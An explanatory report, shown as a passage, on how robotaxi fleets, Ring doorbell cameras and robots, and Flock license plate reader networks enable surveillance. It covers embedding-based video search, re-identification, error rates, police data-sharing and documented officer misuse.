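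### Lasting facts and brief events

The taxi study counts a street as covered if a car passes it once a day, even though the street goes unwatched for almost all of that day. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) describes a study of Porto in which 100 taxis covered the city remarkably well at certain times but did not return often enough for some uses. The survey also cites an estimate that it would take 1,700 taxis to visit at least half the squares on a grid of Beijing within an hour. O'Keeffe and colleagues needed 211 to cover half the city's streets in a day. The two studies measured coverage differently, but frequent visits clearly require many more vehicles than a single visit does.

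Suppose that cars from one fleet pass a house at random, twice an hour on average, and that each sees the front door for 15 seconds. Two people argue on the doorstep for five minutes. A car will record at least part of the argument if its 15 seconds overlap with those five minutes, which happens if it arrives within a window of 5 minutes and 15 seconds, or 0.0875 hours. The expected number of such cars is $2 \times 0.0875 = 0.175$, so the chance of at least one is

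$$1 - e^{-0.175} \approx 16\%.$$

The fleet will probably miss the argument. But if a visitor's car is parked outside for eight hours, robotaxis would pass it an average of 16 times, and the chance that none does is about one in nine million.

Even on a very quiet street, a fleet is likely to record something that happens every night. Suppose a visitor parks there for eight hours each night and one fleet car passes per day, at a random hour. The fleet car has a one in three chance of passing while the visitor's car is there. Over 30 nights, the fleet would see the parked car ten times on average, and the chance of at least three sightings is more than 99.9 percent. A fleet is therefore much better at recording lasting facts, such as where someone sleeps or works, than brief events like a robbery.

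The example assumes that the cars pass independently and at a steady rate, with a clear view each time. Robotaxis actually bunch together, and they probably drive less at three in the morning than at six in the evening. If parked vans block the view on half of the passes, the chance of recording the argument falls to about 8 percent, while the car parked for eight hours is still almost certain to appear. With clear views and five times as many cars on the same streets, the chance of recording the argument would rise to 58 percent.

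### How a search in words works

Recording a parked car is of little use to anyone who cannot find it again. One way to make video searchable is to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its content. The process has four steps:

1. Software takes frames from the video at regular intervals, such as one per second.
2. A vision-language model turns each frame into an embedding. The system stores it with the time, the place and the camera.
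3. A user types a request, such as "a man in a green coat outside a clinic", and the model turns the words into a list of the same length.
4. The system compares that list with the stored ones and shows the frames that match best.

Words and pictures can be compared in this way because developers train the model on large numbers of captioned pictures. They adjust it until each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

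A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the request and $v$ is the embedding of a frame. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the request is (0.8, 0.6), a frame at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 and a frame at (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity of 0.28, so the system would list the first frame above the second.

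In recent tests, searching for videos by description worked well on some material and badly on other material. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, includes 13 tests of finding a video from a description. It scores each test from 0 to 100 by how high the right video ranks in the first ten results. When there is one right answer, first place earns 100, second place 63 and tenth place 29. The model Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B averaged 75.8, with scores ranging from 99.5 on the two easiest tests to 27.6 on one built around descriptions of sounds, which a model that works from pictures probably cannot match to videos. It scored 74.0 on MSR-VTT, a widely used set of general web videos, and 53.9 on a set of cooking videos.

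The cooking result may be a better guide to fleet recordings, because many cooking clips look alike and so do many hours of street. Most of the test videos also come from the internet and were filmed to show something, while a robotaxi's cameras record whatever is there, often small, far away and at the edge of the picture. However, a smaller version of the model, with about a quarter of the parameters, averaged 72.8, so an operator could get most of the benefit without the largest model.

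Search results also depend on how often the software takes a frame. The tests in *Towards Universal Video Retrieval* (2025) used eight frames from each video, whatever its length. In an hour-long recording, those frames would be more than seven minutes apart, and a pedestrian in view for 15 seconds would usually appear in none of them. To find pedestrians, an operator would have to cut the video into short clips or index it every second or so.

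### An index that outlasts the video

An index covering every second of a fleet's driving takes little storage. If 1,000 cars each record for ten hours a day and the operator indexes one frame a second from one camera on each car, the index covers 36 million frames a day. Storing each frame as an embedding of 512 two-byte numbers takes about 1 KB, so the whole day's index takes up about 37 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick. At 4 megabits per second, the video itself would take up 18,000 GB, nearly 500 times as much.

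Indexing all 29 cameras that a Waymo car can carry would take only about 1,000 GB of storage a day for the 1,000 cars. A single server could compare a typed request with the 36 million embeddings from one camera on each car in seconds.

An operator could therefore delete the video after a few days and keep the index for years. Someone could still search for "ambulance outside a house" and get a list of times and addresses, or turn a new photograph into an embedding and look for similar entries from last year. A retention rule that covers only video would still allow these searches, but without the video, nobody could check whether a result was right.

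An embedding of a whole street scene may contain little information about any one person in it. To search for people, a system can cut out each person it detects and embed each cutout separately. With an average of five people per frame, this would add 180 million entries, or about 184 GB, to the index each day. That is still around a hundredth of the size of the video.

### Following one person from camera to camera

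Re-identification means recognizing the same person or vehicle in recordings made at different places or times. It usually works like a search by written description, except that the query is a picture. The system compares a picture of, say, a woman at a bus stop with a gallery of stored pictures and returns the closest matches, as *REMIND* (2026) describes. It can then order the matches by time and place to reconstruct her route.

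Researchers have developed these systems on standard image collections of people and vehicles, such as Market-1501, MSMT17 and VeRi-776. *REMIND* describes the resulting models as robust to changes in viewpoint and lighting. But a model that does well on one collection may have learned features specific to that collection's cameras. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compared 11 models on 9 datasets and found that models trained with labelled pictures of people do very well on data like their training data but "crumble" on data from elsewhere.

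That weakness would matter a great deal for a moving fleet, because the background, angle and light change from street to street. Balasubramanian also found that models trained to connect pictures with language held up surprisingly well on unfamiliar data, although nobody had trained them for re-identification. An operator might therefore be able to follow people with the same general model that it uses to search its video in words.

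Researchers are also applying the technique indoors. *REMIND* helps a robot find its way around a building by remembering what individual objects, such as chairs and backpacks, look like and recognizing them later. When the robot recognizes a particular chair, it can work out its own location. Someone with access to the robot's memory could also learn that the same backpack was in the hallway on three mornings.

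Mistakes build up when a system links one sighting to the next. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a route with five links is entirely correct only 59 percent of the time. The time and place of each sighting help rule out some errors, since a woman at a bus stop cannot be ten miles away two minutes later. Clothes are a weaker clue from one day to the next. A readable number plate is much more reliable, which is one reason cars are easier to follow than people.

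### What a small error rate does to a large collection

Suppose a search for the man in the green coat wrongly flags one frame in every 100,000. In 36 million frames a day, that produces 360 false matches. If the man appears in ten frames and the search finds nine of them, only about 2 percent of the results show him.

At ten seconds a picture, a person could check all 369 results in about an hour, so the false matches would not be much of an obstacle. Many of the false matches would also come in groups, since a stranger in a similar coat who stays in view for 15 seconds can produce 15 of them.

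The error rate matters less when the searcher already knows roughly where and when to look. If detectives search only one of the ten hours and 1 percent of the streets, they have 36,000 frames to search and can expect fewer than one false match. San Diego's detectives used the streetlight cameras much as described here, starting from the time and place of a crime.

The error rate matters much more when a system runs all the time. At the same rate, a list of 100 wanted people would produce 36,000 false matches a day, too many for most police departments to check properly. A system that returns the closest match adds another risk, because it will always return somebody, even if the person being sought never went near one of the cars. If an officer then stops that person without checking the match, the search has harmed someone unconnected to the case.

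### What the cameras miss

Sending all the video from a large fleet to a central server is expensive. In the example above, each car would upload 18 GB a day from a single camera. An index made inside the car would be only about 37 MB, so limited bandwidth does much less to protect people from the upload of an index than from the upload of video.

Resolution is a harder limit to overcome. Wang and Feng give the usual sensing range of a self-driving car as 60 to 120 metres, but noticing a car at that distance is much easier than identifying it. In an image from a camera with 40 pixels per degree of view, a face 16 centimetres across is about 12 pixels wide at 30 metres, too few for reliable recognition. An American number plate at that distance is about 23 pixels wide, or roughly three for each character, though the camera may still show the colour of a coat. At 5 metres the face is 73 pixels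 wide, so a robotaxi in the nearest lane may get a good picture of someone on the kerb, and a delivery robot on the pavement often will.

A row of parked cars can hide much of the pavement from a robotaxi, and vehicles in heavy traffic hide one another. Even so, Wang and Feng cite a finding that automated vehicles making up less than 10 percent of traffic can observe, on average, more than half of all vehicles.

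Most fleets do not publicly offer a way to search their recordings by text or track a person across them. Fixed-camera companies have gone further. Ring's Search Party looks for lost dogs, and Flock offers police free-text search. Fleet developers have good reason to build similar tools for their own use. The delivery company in the earlier example indexed its video to find near misses with wheelchairs.

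## What happened when doorbell cameras were linked together?

Ring built its camera network one household at a time. Many of its cameras are built into doorbells or outdoor lights, and they record when they detect movement and alert the owner's phone (Common Dreams, 2020). On a single house, a camera shows the owner who is at the door. The company, which Amazon bought in 2018, later made it easier for police to request videos, and then let one search run across a whole neighbourhood's cameras. Most of these changes needed new software or a new contract, but no new cameras.

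### Police requests, withdrawn and restored

By July 2020, hundreds of American police departments had official partnerships with Ring, according to EFF research that Common Dreams published. Officers could select an area on a digital map and ask the Ring owners inside it for video, according to TWiT's *Is Amazon’s Ring Drone Cam a Privacy Risk?* (2026), which summarizes an interview with EFF's Matthew Guariglia. Owners could refuse. Without the map, an officer would have had to walk down the street, look for cameras and knock on each door, so the tool mainly saved police time. This matters because the effort helps keep police from collecting video for trivial reasons or of people who are merely protesting. According to EFF, police have used Ring devices to spy on protesters.

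Ring has admitted giving police footage without the owner's consent in what EFF calls vaguely described "emergencies". In a July 2022 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Amazon said Ring had done this 11 times so far that year. That is very few for a company with millions of customers, but Ring itself decided whether each case was an emergency, and owners had no chance to object beforehand.

In January 2024, Ring said it would remove the request tool from Neighbors, its app for sharing local safety alerts. Guariglia (2025), in *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance*, lists this among the company's reforms, along with ending its formal police partnerships and introducing end-to-end encryption. Police could still ask a judge for a warrant.

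The change lasted little more than a year. EFF reported that Ring announced a partnership in April 2025 with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, to let officers ask owners for footage again. Owners now receive the requests through a feature called Community Requests and can still ignore them. EFF also mentioned reports that Ring was exploring live streaming from cameras whose owners agreed. Live streaming would go well beyond requests for past footage, because an officer could watch a street before anyone had done anything wrong.

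Guariglia doubts that safety explains the reversal, because violent crime in the United States was near historic lows. There is still a fair case for the tool, since someone whose doorbell recorded a hit-and-run may be glad to help, and a request the owner can refuse is less coercive than a warrant. The bigger problem for a buyer is that the policy can change after the purchase. Anyone who chose a Ring camera in mid-2024 because the company had stopped passing on police requests was subject to the opposite policy a year later.

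### Employees had more access than the police

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Ring of failing to restrict which customers' videos its employees and contractors could watch. Barr (2023) reports in *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video* that, according to the complaint, every employee had full access to every customer's video before 2017. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bathrooms and bedrooms over several months, until a colleague noticed. The FTC also alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent.

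Outsiders also gained access to Ring cameras. The Record's *FTC*, a news story on the complaint, reports that despite warnings, Ring failed to stop two common kinds of attack, credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites, and brute-force attacks, in which software guesses passwords in bulk. Some intruders then used people's own indoor cameras to harass and spy on them, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

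Ring (2023) disagreed with the FTC's allegations and said it had dealt with the problems well before the inquiry began. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. The order included a $5.8 million judgment, according to Ubergizmo's *Ring Launches an Indoor Flying Camera and a Wheeled Security Robot* (2026). The FTC (2024) later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds through 117,044 PayPal payments averaging about $48.

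The order also required Ring to delete data, including models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Deleting a whole model avoids Tau's problem of being unable to "un-train" one. But a company loses far more by deleting a model than by deleting one customer's files, so this remedy is probably realistic only after serious misconduct.

### How Search Party finds a dog

Ring introduced Search Party in autumn 2025. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, describes the basic idea, which is to use neighbours' cameras to look for a lost dog:

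1. The dog's owner uploads a photo of it.
2. Software looks for a similar dog in recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras that have the feature switched on.
3. If it finds a possible match, it alerts the owner of that camera.
4. The camera's owner looks at the clip and decides whether to share it.

The feature is on by default, so the software searches a camera's recordings unless the owner has found the setting and switched it off. The owner must still choose to share a clip. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, calls the system entirely voluntary and told Fortune that if a neighbour chooses not to share, "your privacy is totally fine, no one knows." That is a reasonable description of sharing, the fourth step, but not of the automatic search in the second step.

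The default probably decides whether the feature works at all. Take a dog that runs past eight Ring cameras. Assume that the software recognizes it every time, that half of the owners who get an alert share the clip, and that two clips are enough to show which way the dog went. If $p$ is the chance that any one camera supplies a clip, and owners decide independently, the chance of getting at least two is

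$$1-(1-p)^8-8p(1-p)^7.$$

If 95 percent of owners leave the feature on, $p$ is 0.475 and the chance is about 95 percent. If the feature were off by default and one owner in ten switched it on, $p$ would be 0.05 and the chance about 6 percent. Ring therefore has a legitimate reason to prefer having the feature on by default. But the formula applies equally to anything else that moves past eight houses.

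Ring says Search Party cannot find people because the company designed it to match dogs. Critics mainly argue that Ring could adapt it to search for people, since uploading a picture, searching nearby cameras and alerting their owners would work in much the same way. Ring already promotes Search Party for tracking wildfires as well, so the company can evidently change what the software looks for.

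Telling one person from another is harder than spotting smoke, and the re-identification models described earlier still make many mistakes on unfamiliar cameras. But a company that wanted to search for people would already have what is hardest to assemble: the cameras, their internet connections and owners who have left the setting on. The critics are right that the network could be adapted to search for people, though they have less evidence about Ring's intentions. The current design also keeps a useful check, because a camera's owner sees each match before anyone else does.

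### Familiar Faces

Ring does recognize people in a separate feature called Familiar Faces, which tells an owner who is at the door. The owner switches it on, then saves and names the faces of friends and relatives. Systems of this kind usually turn each saved face into an embedding, written here as $g_1$ to $g_k$. When somebody comes into view, the software makes an embedding $f$ of the new face and names the visitor if

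$$\max_j \cos(f,g_j) \geq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer sets. With a low threshold, the doorbell will sometimes call a stranger by a friend's name. With a high one, it may fail to recognize the friend in a hat.

The software has to compute $f$ for a courier before it can check whether the courier is on the list. So the feature scans everyone who comes to the door, including people who have never heard of it. EFF argues that many state laws require a company to get a person's affirmative consent before running face recognition on them. The doorbell's owner can't give that consent for the courier.

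In February 2026, EFF warned that "it doesn't take much to imagine Ring eventually combining" Familiar Faces and Search Party, as quoted in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). Familiar Faces can identify only people on one household's list, while Search Party looks for dogs across many households. A combined version could follow a named person from house to house. Markey urged Amazon to drop Familiar Faces.

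### The Flock deal that never started

In October 2025, Ring and Flock Safety, whose license plate readers many police departments use, announced plans to connect Ring's Community Requests to Flock's software. The connection would have made it easier for police to request and receive doorbell video, but owners would still have chosen whether to send it.

Then, in February 2026, Ring showed a 30-second advertisement for Search Party during the Super Bowl, in which cameras throughout a neighbourhood tracked a lost dog. Many viewers found it sinister, asked whether the cameras could track people and said they would turn the feature off. Within days, Ring and Flock cancelled their planned integration. Ring said it "would require significantly more time and resources than anticipated". The integration never went live, and both companies said that no Ring customer's video had reached Flock.

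Search Party had nothing to do with Flock, whose spokesperson told Gioino the company had not known the advertisement was coming. Ring's announcement did not mention the advertisement. The timing suggests the backlash played some part, but neither company has confirmed this. Siminoff called the reaction "a shame" and said people had made up "their own narrative" of how the system worked.

Public anger may have helped to stop one partnership, but the underlying system remained. Ring kept Community Requests, and Siminoff continued to defend Search Party. People took notice only after a national television advertisement during the Super Bowl. A robot maker that adds a similar search in a routine software update, without that publicity, might never face the same reaction.

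### Do doorbell cameras reduce crime?

Ring's founder describes the company's mission as reducing crime in neighbourhoods, but independent evidence on whether the cameras do this is limited and not very encouraging. A 2020 commentary, *Amazon's Ring drone camera sets a bad precedent for privacy*, says the evidence suggests that Ring's cooperation with police does not reduce crime rates. When NBC News asked 40 police agencies that year what Ring's footage had achieved, 13 said it had led to no arrests, and several large cities could not say. Guariglia made a similar point in an interview with TWiT, saying that cameras often document an incident without stopping it.

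The effect of doorbell cameras on burglary is hard to measure, partly because burglary is fairly rare in any one neighbourhood. Suppose an area has 40 burglaries one year and 30 the next, after residents have installed cameras. If burglaries happen independently, the difference between two such counts typically varies by about $\sqrt{40+30} \approx 8$ through chance alone, so a fall of ten is very weak evidence that the cameras worked. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 10 percent, a study would need about 1,500 burglaries in the areas without cameras, and equally large areas with them. It would also have to check whether burglars had moved a few streets away.

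Doorbell video must sometimes help detectives solve crimes, as San Diego's streetlight footage did, but it isn't known how often a case depends on it. So far, the evidence that it sometimes helps detectives is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents crime.

### Ring's flying and rolling cameras

On 10 November 2026, Ring announced its first two robots under the name Ring Robotics. Ubergizmo gives these details:

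| | Drone Cam | Rover Cam |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Homes | Businesses |
| US price | $249.99 | $999.99 |
| US shipping | 27 January 2027, if the Federal Communications Commission authorizes it | 16 December 2026 |
| Range | Up to 8 minutes in the air | One indoor floor of up to 5,000 square feet |
| Microphone | None | Yes, with a button to switch it off |
| At the dock or charger | Camera off | Can record if it detects a person, unless Sleep Mode is on |

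The drone can fly a preset route, or take off when another Ring camera, sensor or alarm is triggered. It depends on cloud computing, and if the Wi-Fi fails, it can only land, according to Inquisitr's *Ring unveils $249.99 indoor camera drone and $999.99 patrol robot* (2026). Siminoff said Ring had struggled to build a practical design for less than $250, and started again about a year earlier with a simpler drone that relies more on the cloud. The low price was therefore one reason for sending data out of the house.

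There is a reasonable privacy case for the drone. A family that would otherwise put fixed cameras in several rooms could buy one drone that stays off in its dock most of the time. "People like indoor cameras, but they don't necessarily want them everywhere," Siminoff said. Five full flights a day would produce at most 40 minutes of video. Unlike a doorbell camera, the drone also lets guests know when it is coming, because its propellers buzz loudly.

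The Rover offers less protection. Sleep Mode lowers its camera mast, but the employer decides when to use it, and an employee who walks past the charger may be recorded without knowing. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group, warned that the robots would undermine the privacy of workers and customers. The nannies and cleaners interviewed in Britain had the same problem with fixed cameras in their employers' homes.

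Ring encrypts video from both machines with a system it calls Throw Away the Key, which changes the key every five minutes, according to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026). Ring can keep copies of the keys for up to 24 hours to run features the owner has switched on, and says it then deletes them. EFF's *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) concludes that this doesn't deliver real privacy. Guariglia told TWiT that police could try to get footage from Amazon during those 24 hours.

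*Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy* (Guariglia and Budington, 2026) advises customers to think twice before buying the drone. In the TWiT interview, Guariglia was also concerned about the drone's map of the home. He said Amazon had explained little about how it stores and uses these maps, or whether it deletes them when a customer closes an account. He also worried that an owner who answers a Community Request with indoor video could show the police a guest, a child's bedroom or a neighbour who had come to dinner, without those people having any say. The drone has not shipped yet, so these objections concern its design and Ring's record, and there is no evidence so far of harm from the product itself.

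### What carries over to robots

Default settings matter at least as much on a robot as on a doorbell. Most owners of a robot vacuum or a humanoid will never open the privacy menu, so most of the machines will keep the settings the maker chose. Ecovacs asks owners to opt in before it trains AI on their pictures. If it switched to an opt-out, it could collect far more images without selling another vacuum.

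Robots, like doorbell cameras, can also gain new features through software updates after they are sold. Ring added Search Party to cameras that people had bought to see who was at the door. Robots depend even more on updates, because their makers have to keep improving the models that move them, and an owner who refuses updates may end up with a robot that works badly or isn't safe. The owner can't easily accept better navigation and decline a new search feature unless the maker offers them separately.

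A shared account also connects devices that would be fairly harmless on their own. With Ring's drone, movement at the front door can start a recording inside the house. This connection makes a stolen password more dangerous. An intruder in a Ring account could once look through whichever cameras the family had installed. If the account also controls a robot, the intruder might also be able to send its camera to another room.

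Doorbell cameras differ from robotaxi fleets in coverage and even more in ownership. A doorbell camera records the same few metres all day, so it can capture a short argument that passing robotaxis would probably miss, but it provides no footage of streets where nobody has bought one. The videos from a street with 40 doorbells belong to 40 households, and a detective who uses Community Requests needs each household's consent to get its video. The owner of a household robot might also refuse, but a robotaxi company holds the recordings from all its cars, so it can give police footage from the whole street with a single decision.

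## What did license plate reader networks show about shared data?

A license plate reader is a camera system that logs the plate, place and time of passing vehicles. Thousands of American police departments, towns and businesses have these cameras, and each decides what to share. Households with doorbell cameras also decide what to share, but they answer police requests one at a time. A police department can tick a box once to let officers in other states search its records from then on without asking.

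### From a photograph to a travel history

When a car passes, a plate reader typically takes a colour photograph and a black-and-white infrared picture. It also records the date, the time and, on most systems, the GPS position, according to a talk from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. Software then turns the plate image into text. Flock Safety also uses AI to describe the vehicle, so an officer without a plate number can search for, say, a white minivan with bumper stickers.

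The system immediately checks each plate against hot lists of vehicles that police are looking for and alerts officers to a match. It also stores the record, even if nobody is looking for the car. An officer can later type in the plate and see where and when cameras recorded it. Flock's standard retention period was 30 days, and in August 2026 the company announced that it would cut this to seven.

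A license plate reader network needs to keep far less data to send alerts than to show where a car has been. It could look for a stolen car by checking each plate and deleting it within a second if it matched nothing. Showing where a car was last Tuesday requires a record of every car scanned, because nobody knew then which one the police would ask about. Enough of these records can reveal where someone works or worships, as EFF's *Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2026) points out.

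Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities that record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The United States has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so that averages about 70 scans per vehicle per month. The number varies widely, since someone who commutes past several cameras will be recorded far more often than someone in a village that has none.

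### One box to tick, 4,734 agencies

Flock installed its first camera in 2017 and offered leases at around $3,000 per camera per year, which made plate readers affordable for small-town police. Each customer can keep its data to itself or share it with chosen agencies, with agencies in its state or within a certain distance, or with agencies nationwide. This sharing allows a network search, in which one agency searches data that many others have collected.

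Flock also gave departments a strong reason to choose the widest setting. According to Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026), a small Oregon town's review of its own system, an agency can use National Lookup to search for a plate across the country only if it lets every other participating agency search its own cameras. A chief who wants to trace one car that has left the state therefore has to open the town's records to thousands of departments.

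Woodburn never had more than 23 license plate cameras, but 4,734 agencies searched its network 3,318,618 times between 15 January and 13 November 2025. Woodburn's own officers ran roughly 2,500 searches. Agencies in other states made 99 percent of the searches, and only 306 searches were limited to Woodburn. The searches began almost seven weeks before the town had a camera, because its network was already on the list that other agencies searched.

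In September and October, less than half of one percent of these searches returned a result from Woodburn's cameras, and the town's own officers made about a third of the successful ones. The 3.3 million total therefore doesn't show that police followed millions of people through Woodburn. The council approved 23 cameras to catch local car thieves, but it also let officers in thousands of other places search the records.

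### How one city's log exposed searches for ICE

A national search leaves an entry in the log of every network it covers, so anyone with one city's log can see searches by police across the country. In May 2025, researchers got the log of Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to journalists. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus.

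Flock requires officers to enter a reason for each search. Some typed "immigration", "ICE" or "ICE+ERO", which refers to the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE had no contract with Flock, so it relied on local officers who had access. Some police departments told 404 Media that the searches were informal favours.

The figure of 4,000 could be too high or too low. It includes searches that only might have concerned immigration, and it leaves out any immigration searches for which an officer typed a vague reason like "investigation". The practice did not begin with Flock, since Stanley notes that ICE was already asking friendly local officers to search a Motorola system in 2019.

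### Three routes into Washington's data

Washington State restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, so it is a good test of whether a local rule still works when police share data through a national network. For *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights requested records from 48 police agencies that used Flock. They compared each agency's sharing settings with its logs of who had searched its cameras, and found three ways federal immigration agencies accessed local data.

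At least eight agencies switched on direct sharing of license plate reader data with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.

The "back door" was access that the local agency had not explicitly authorized. Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of at least ten more police departments, including Renton's, whose settings listed no sharing with Border Patrol. The researchers could not establish how this happened. The departments may have enabled National Lookup without realizing who would gain access, or Flock may have given Border Patrol access to the whole system. The second explanation has some support from Oregon, where the Woodburn Police Department found that Flock had given federal agencies broad search powers, beyond National Lookup, during a trial. Flock admitted to a previously undisclosed pilot programme and said it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

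In a "side door" search, a police officer with access searches on behalf of an agency without it. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches and gave "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. The researchers think these searches almost certainly broke state law. Police in other states, where such help is often legal, made thousands of similar searches of Washington's data.

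Only three agencies' logs showed no sign of back-door or side-door searches. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights suggests that these three had given access only to agencies inside Washington. That fits the Mount Vernon and Olympia police, but the study's appendix shows that the third, the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office, shared with outside organizations. Its log also covered only one month. Keeping access within the state probably helps prevent these searches, but the evidence is thin.

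The researchers also found that the settings were a poor guide to who could search what. Renton's settings listed 91 organizations that shared data with its police, but its log showed searches across as many as 6,511 networks. An official who relied on the settings page could have badly underestimated how far the department's searches reached.

State police could still search Flock's networks for immigration enforcement after the company added safeguards against federal access. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that Florida's wildlife conservation police made 38 searches in January 2026 with "immigration" as the reason, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Florida had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers in a federal programme that gives local and state police some immigration powers. The searches were discovered in the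 log of a university in Indiana. Flock replied that its customers own their data, and that it blocks such searches in places where the law forbids cooperation.

Officers have also searched the network for purposes that the towns supplying the data might have refused. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, where state law protects abortion. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) found that, over ten months, more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests.

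### An immigration hot list in local cameras

A town could block all outside searches of its plate records and still help immigration authorities find a car through a hot list, which is a list of wanted plates sent to the town's cameras. The town's records stay where they are.

EFF reported in June 2026 that one such list comes from ICE and reaches police through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database of stolen vehicles, missing persons and other records. Flock's customers can select the list, labeled "Immigration Violator", from a drop-down menu of the database's lists. Only ICE can add records to it. Some of the plates are connected with administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge.

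If a department selects the list, its officers get an alert when a camera detects a car on it. Flock told EFF that ICE gets no alert. The officers could still call ICE or stop the car, which in many places would break local law or the department's policy. Police in Sparks, Nevada, say on their public web page about the cameras that immigration enforcement is a prohibited use, but their records show they use the list.

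Only 13 departments had answered EFF's records requests with documents, far too few to estimate how many of Flock's customers use the list. Some of the 13 had it switched off. The setting is easy to change, but residents can't see it, and a new chief could switch it back on without asking the council.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

Police officers have also used plate readers for personal reasons. The Washington Post found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorized use, 46 of them in cases involving Flock. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

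One was a police chief in Georgia who, according to search logs, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He sent the former girlfriend messages about where she had been, and she bought a hidden-camera detector and asked mechanics to check her car for trackers. He worked 15 miles from her home, and there were cameras along her route to the supermarket, so he probably relied at least partly on data that other agencies had shared. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before a trial.

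Flock has about 140,000 active users, so fifty officers would be one in 2,800. A partner at one of Flock's investors dismissed the cases as "an infinitesimally small number", but the count includes only officers who were caught and whose cases became public. Nobody knows what share of offenders comes to light. If it is one in ten, the true figure is one in 280, and if it is one in a hundred, the true figure is one in 28.

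Many cases of misuse seem to stay hidden. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes a Milwaukee officer who allegedly tracked a partner and the partner's ex nearly 180 times. The case surfaced only because the victims looked up their own plates on a website that collects published search logs. Auditors of older police databases found much more suspected misuse than disciplinary records would suggest. In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor reported that over half of the state's 11,000 law enforcement users had made queries that suggested misuse, according to City Journal. Those queries don't prove misuse, and the driving licence records involved reveal less than a travel history would.

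*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is a longer list from the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is suing cities over their plate readers. It grew from 197 incidents in early September 2026 to 279 by mid-October. Much of that growth probably came from departments and reporters checking search logs more closely, so it doesn't show that misuse was rising. Besides stalking, the list includes wrongful stops, cameras whose owner nobody could identify, and a system in Maine that kept data longer than the law allowed.

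The firm has documented at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of plate reader errors, sometimes at gunpoint. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* notes that cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases. In most of the rest, people had entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's output, mistakes that better cameras would not prevent.

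To estimate how common misuse is, an auditor would need to check a random sample of searches against case files. If a sample of 3,000 searches contained no misuse, the true rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. The auditor still wouldn't know what share of officers misuse the system, because one officer can make many improper searches. An officer in Texas allegedly made more than 10,000.

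### Do plate readers solve or prevent crime?

Police have solved serious cases with license plate cameras. In Woodburn, a man drove over his former girlfriend and evaded arrest for six months, until a Flock alert on his car led officers to him. The Woodburn Police Department credits Flock with 16 arrests and nine recovered stolen vehicles in about eight months. Officers used Flock in 354 of their 1,910 investigations. They recorded the outcome in only 115 of those 354, and in 81 of the 115 Flock had helped, most often by providing a lead.

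Flock Safety makes much larger claims. Its *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that the company's technology supported about a million investigations in 2025, assisted in a fifth of the cases its customers solved and helped find some 10,000 missing people. The estimates come mainly from a survey of nearly 700 customers. The one-fifth figure is based on 307 agencies' own estimates, which Flock weighted with FBI crime data. Departments that like the product may have been more willing to answer. As with San Diego's streetlights, police might also have solved many of the cases anyway.

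Independent studies have had less impressive results. In an early randomized experiment, researchers put plate readers on patrol cars in high-crime areas. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* reports that the experiment found no evidence of an effect. This is weak evidence about today's fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day.

Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied nearly 100 fixed readers in one city, which Reason Foundation identifies as Charlotte, North Carolina. Clearances (cases that police close, usually with an arrest) improved for car theft and robbery after the readers were installed, especially where there were many of them. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once Koper and Lum accounted for other differences between cases.

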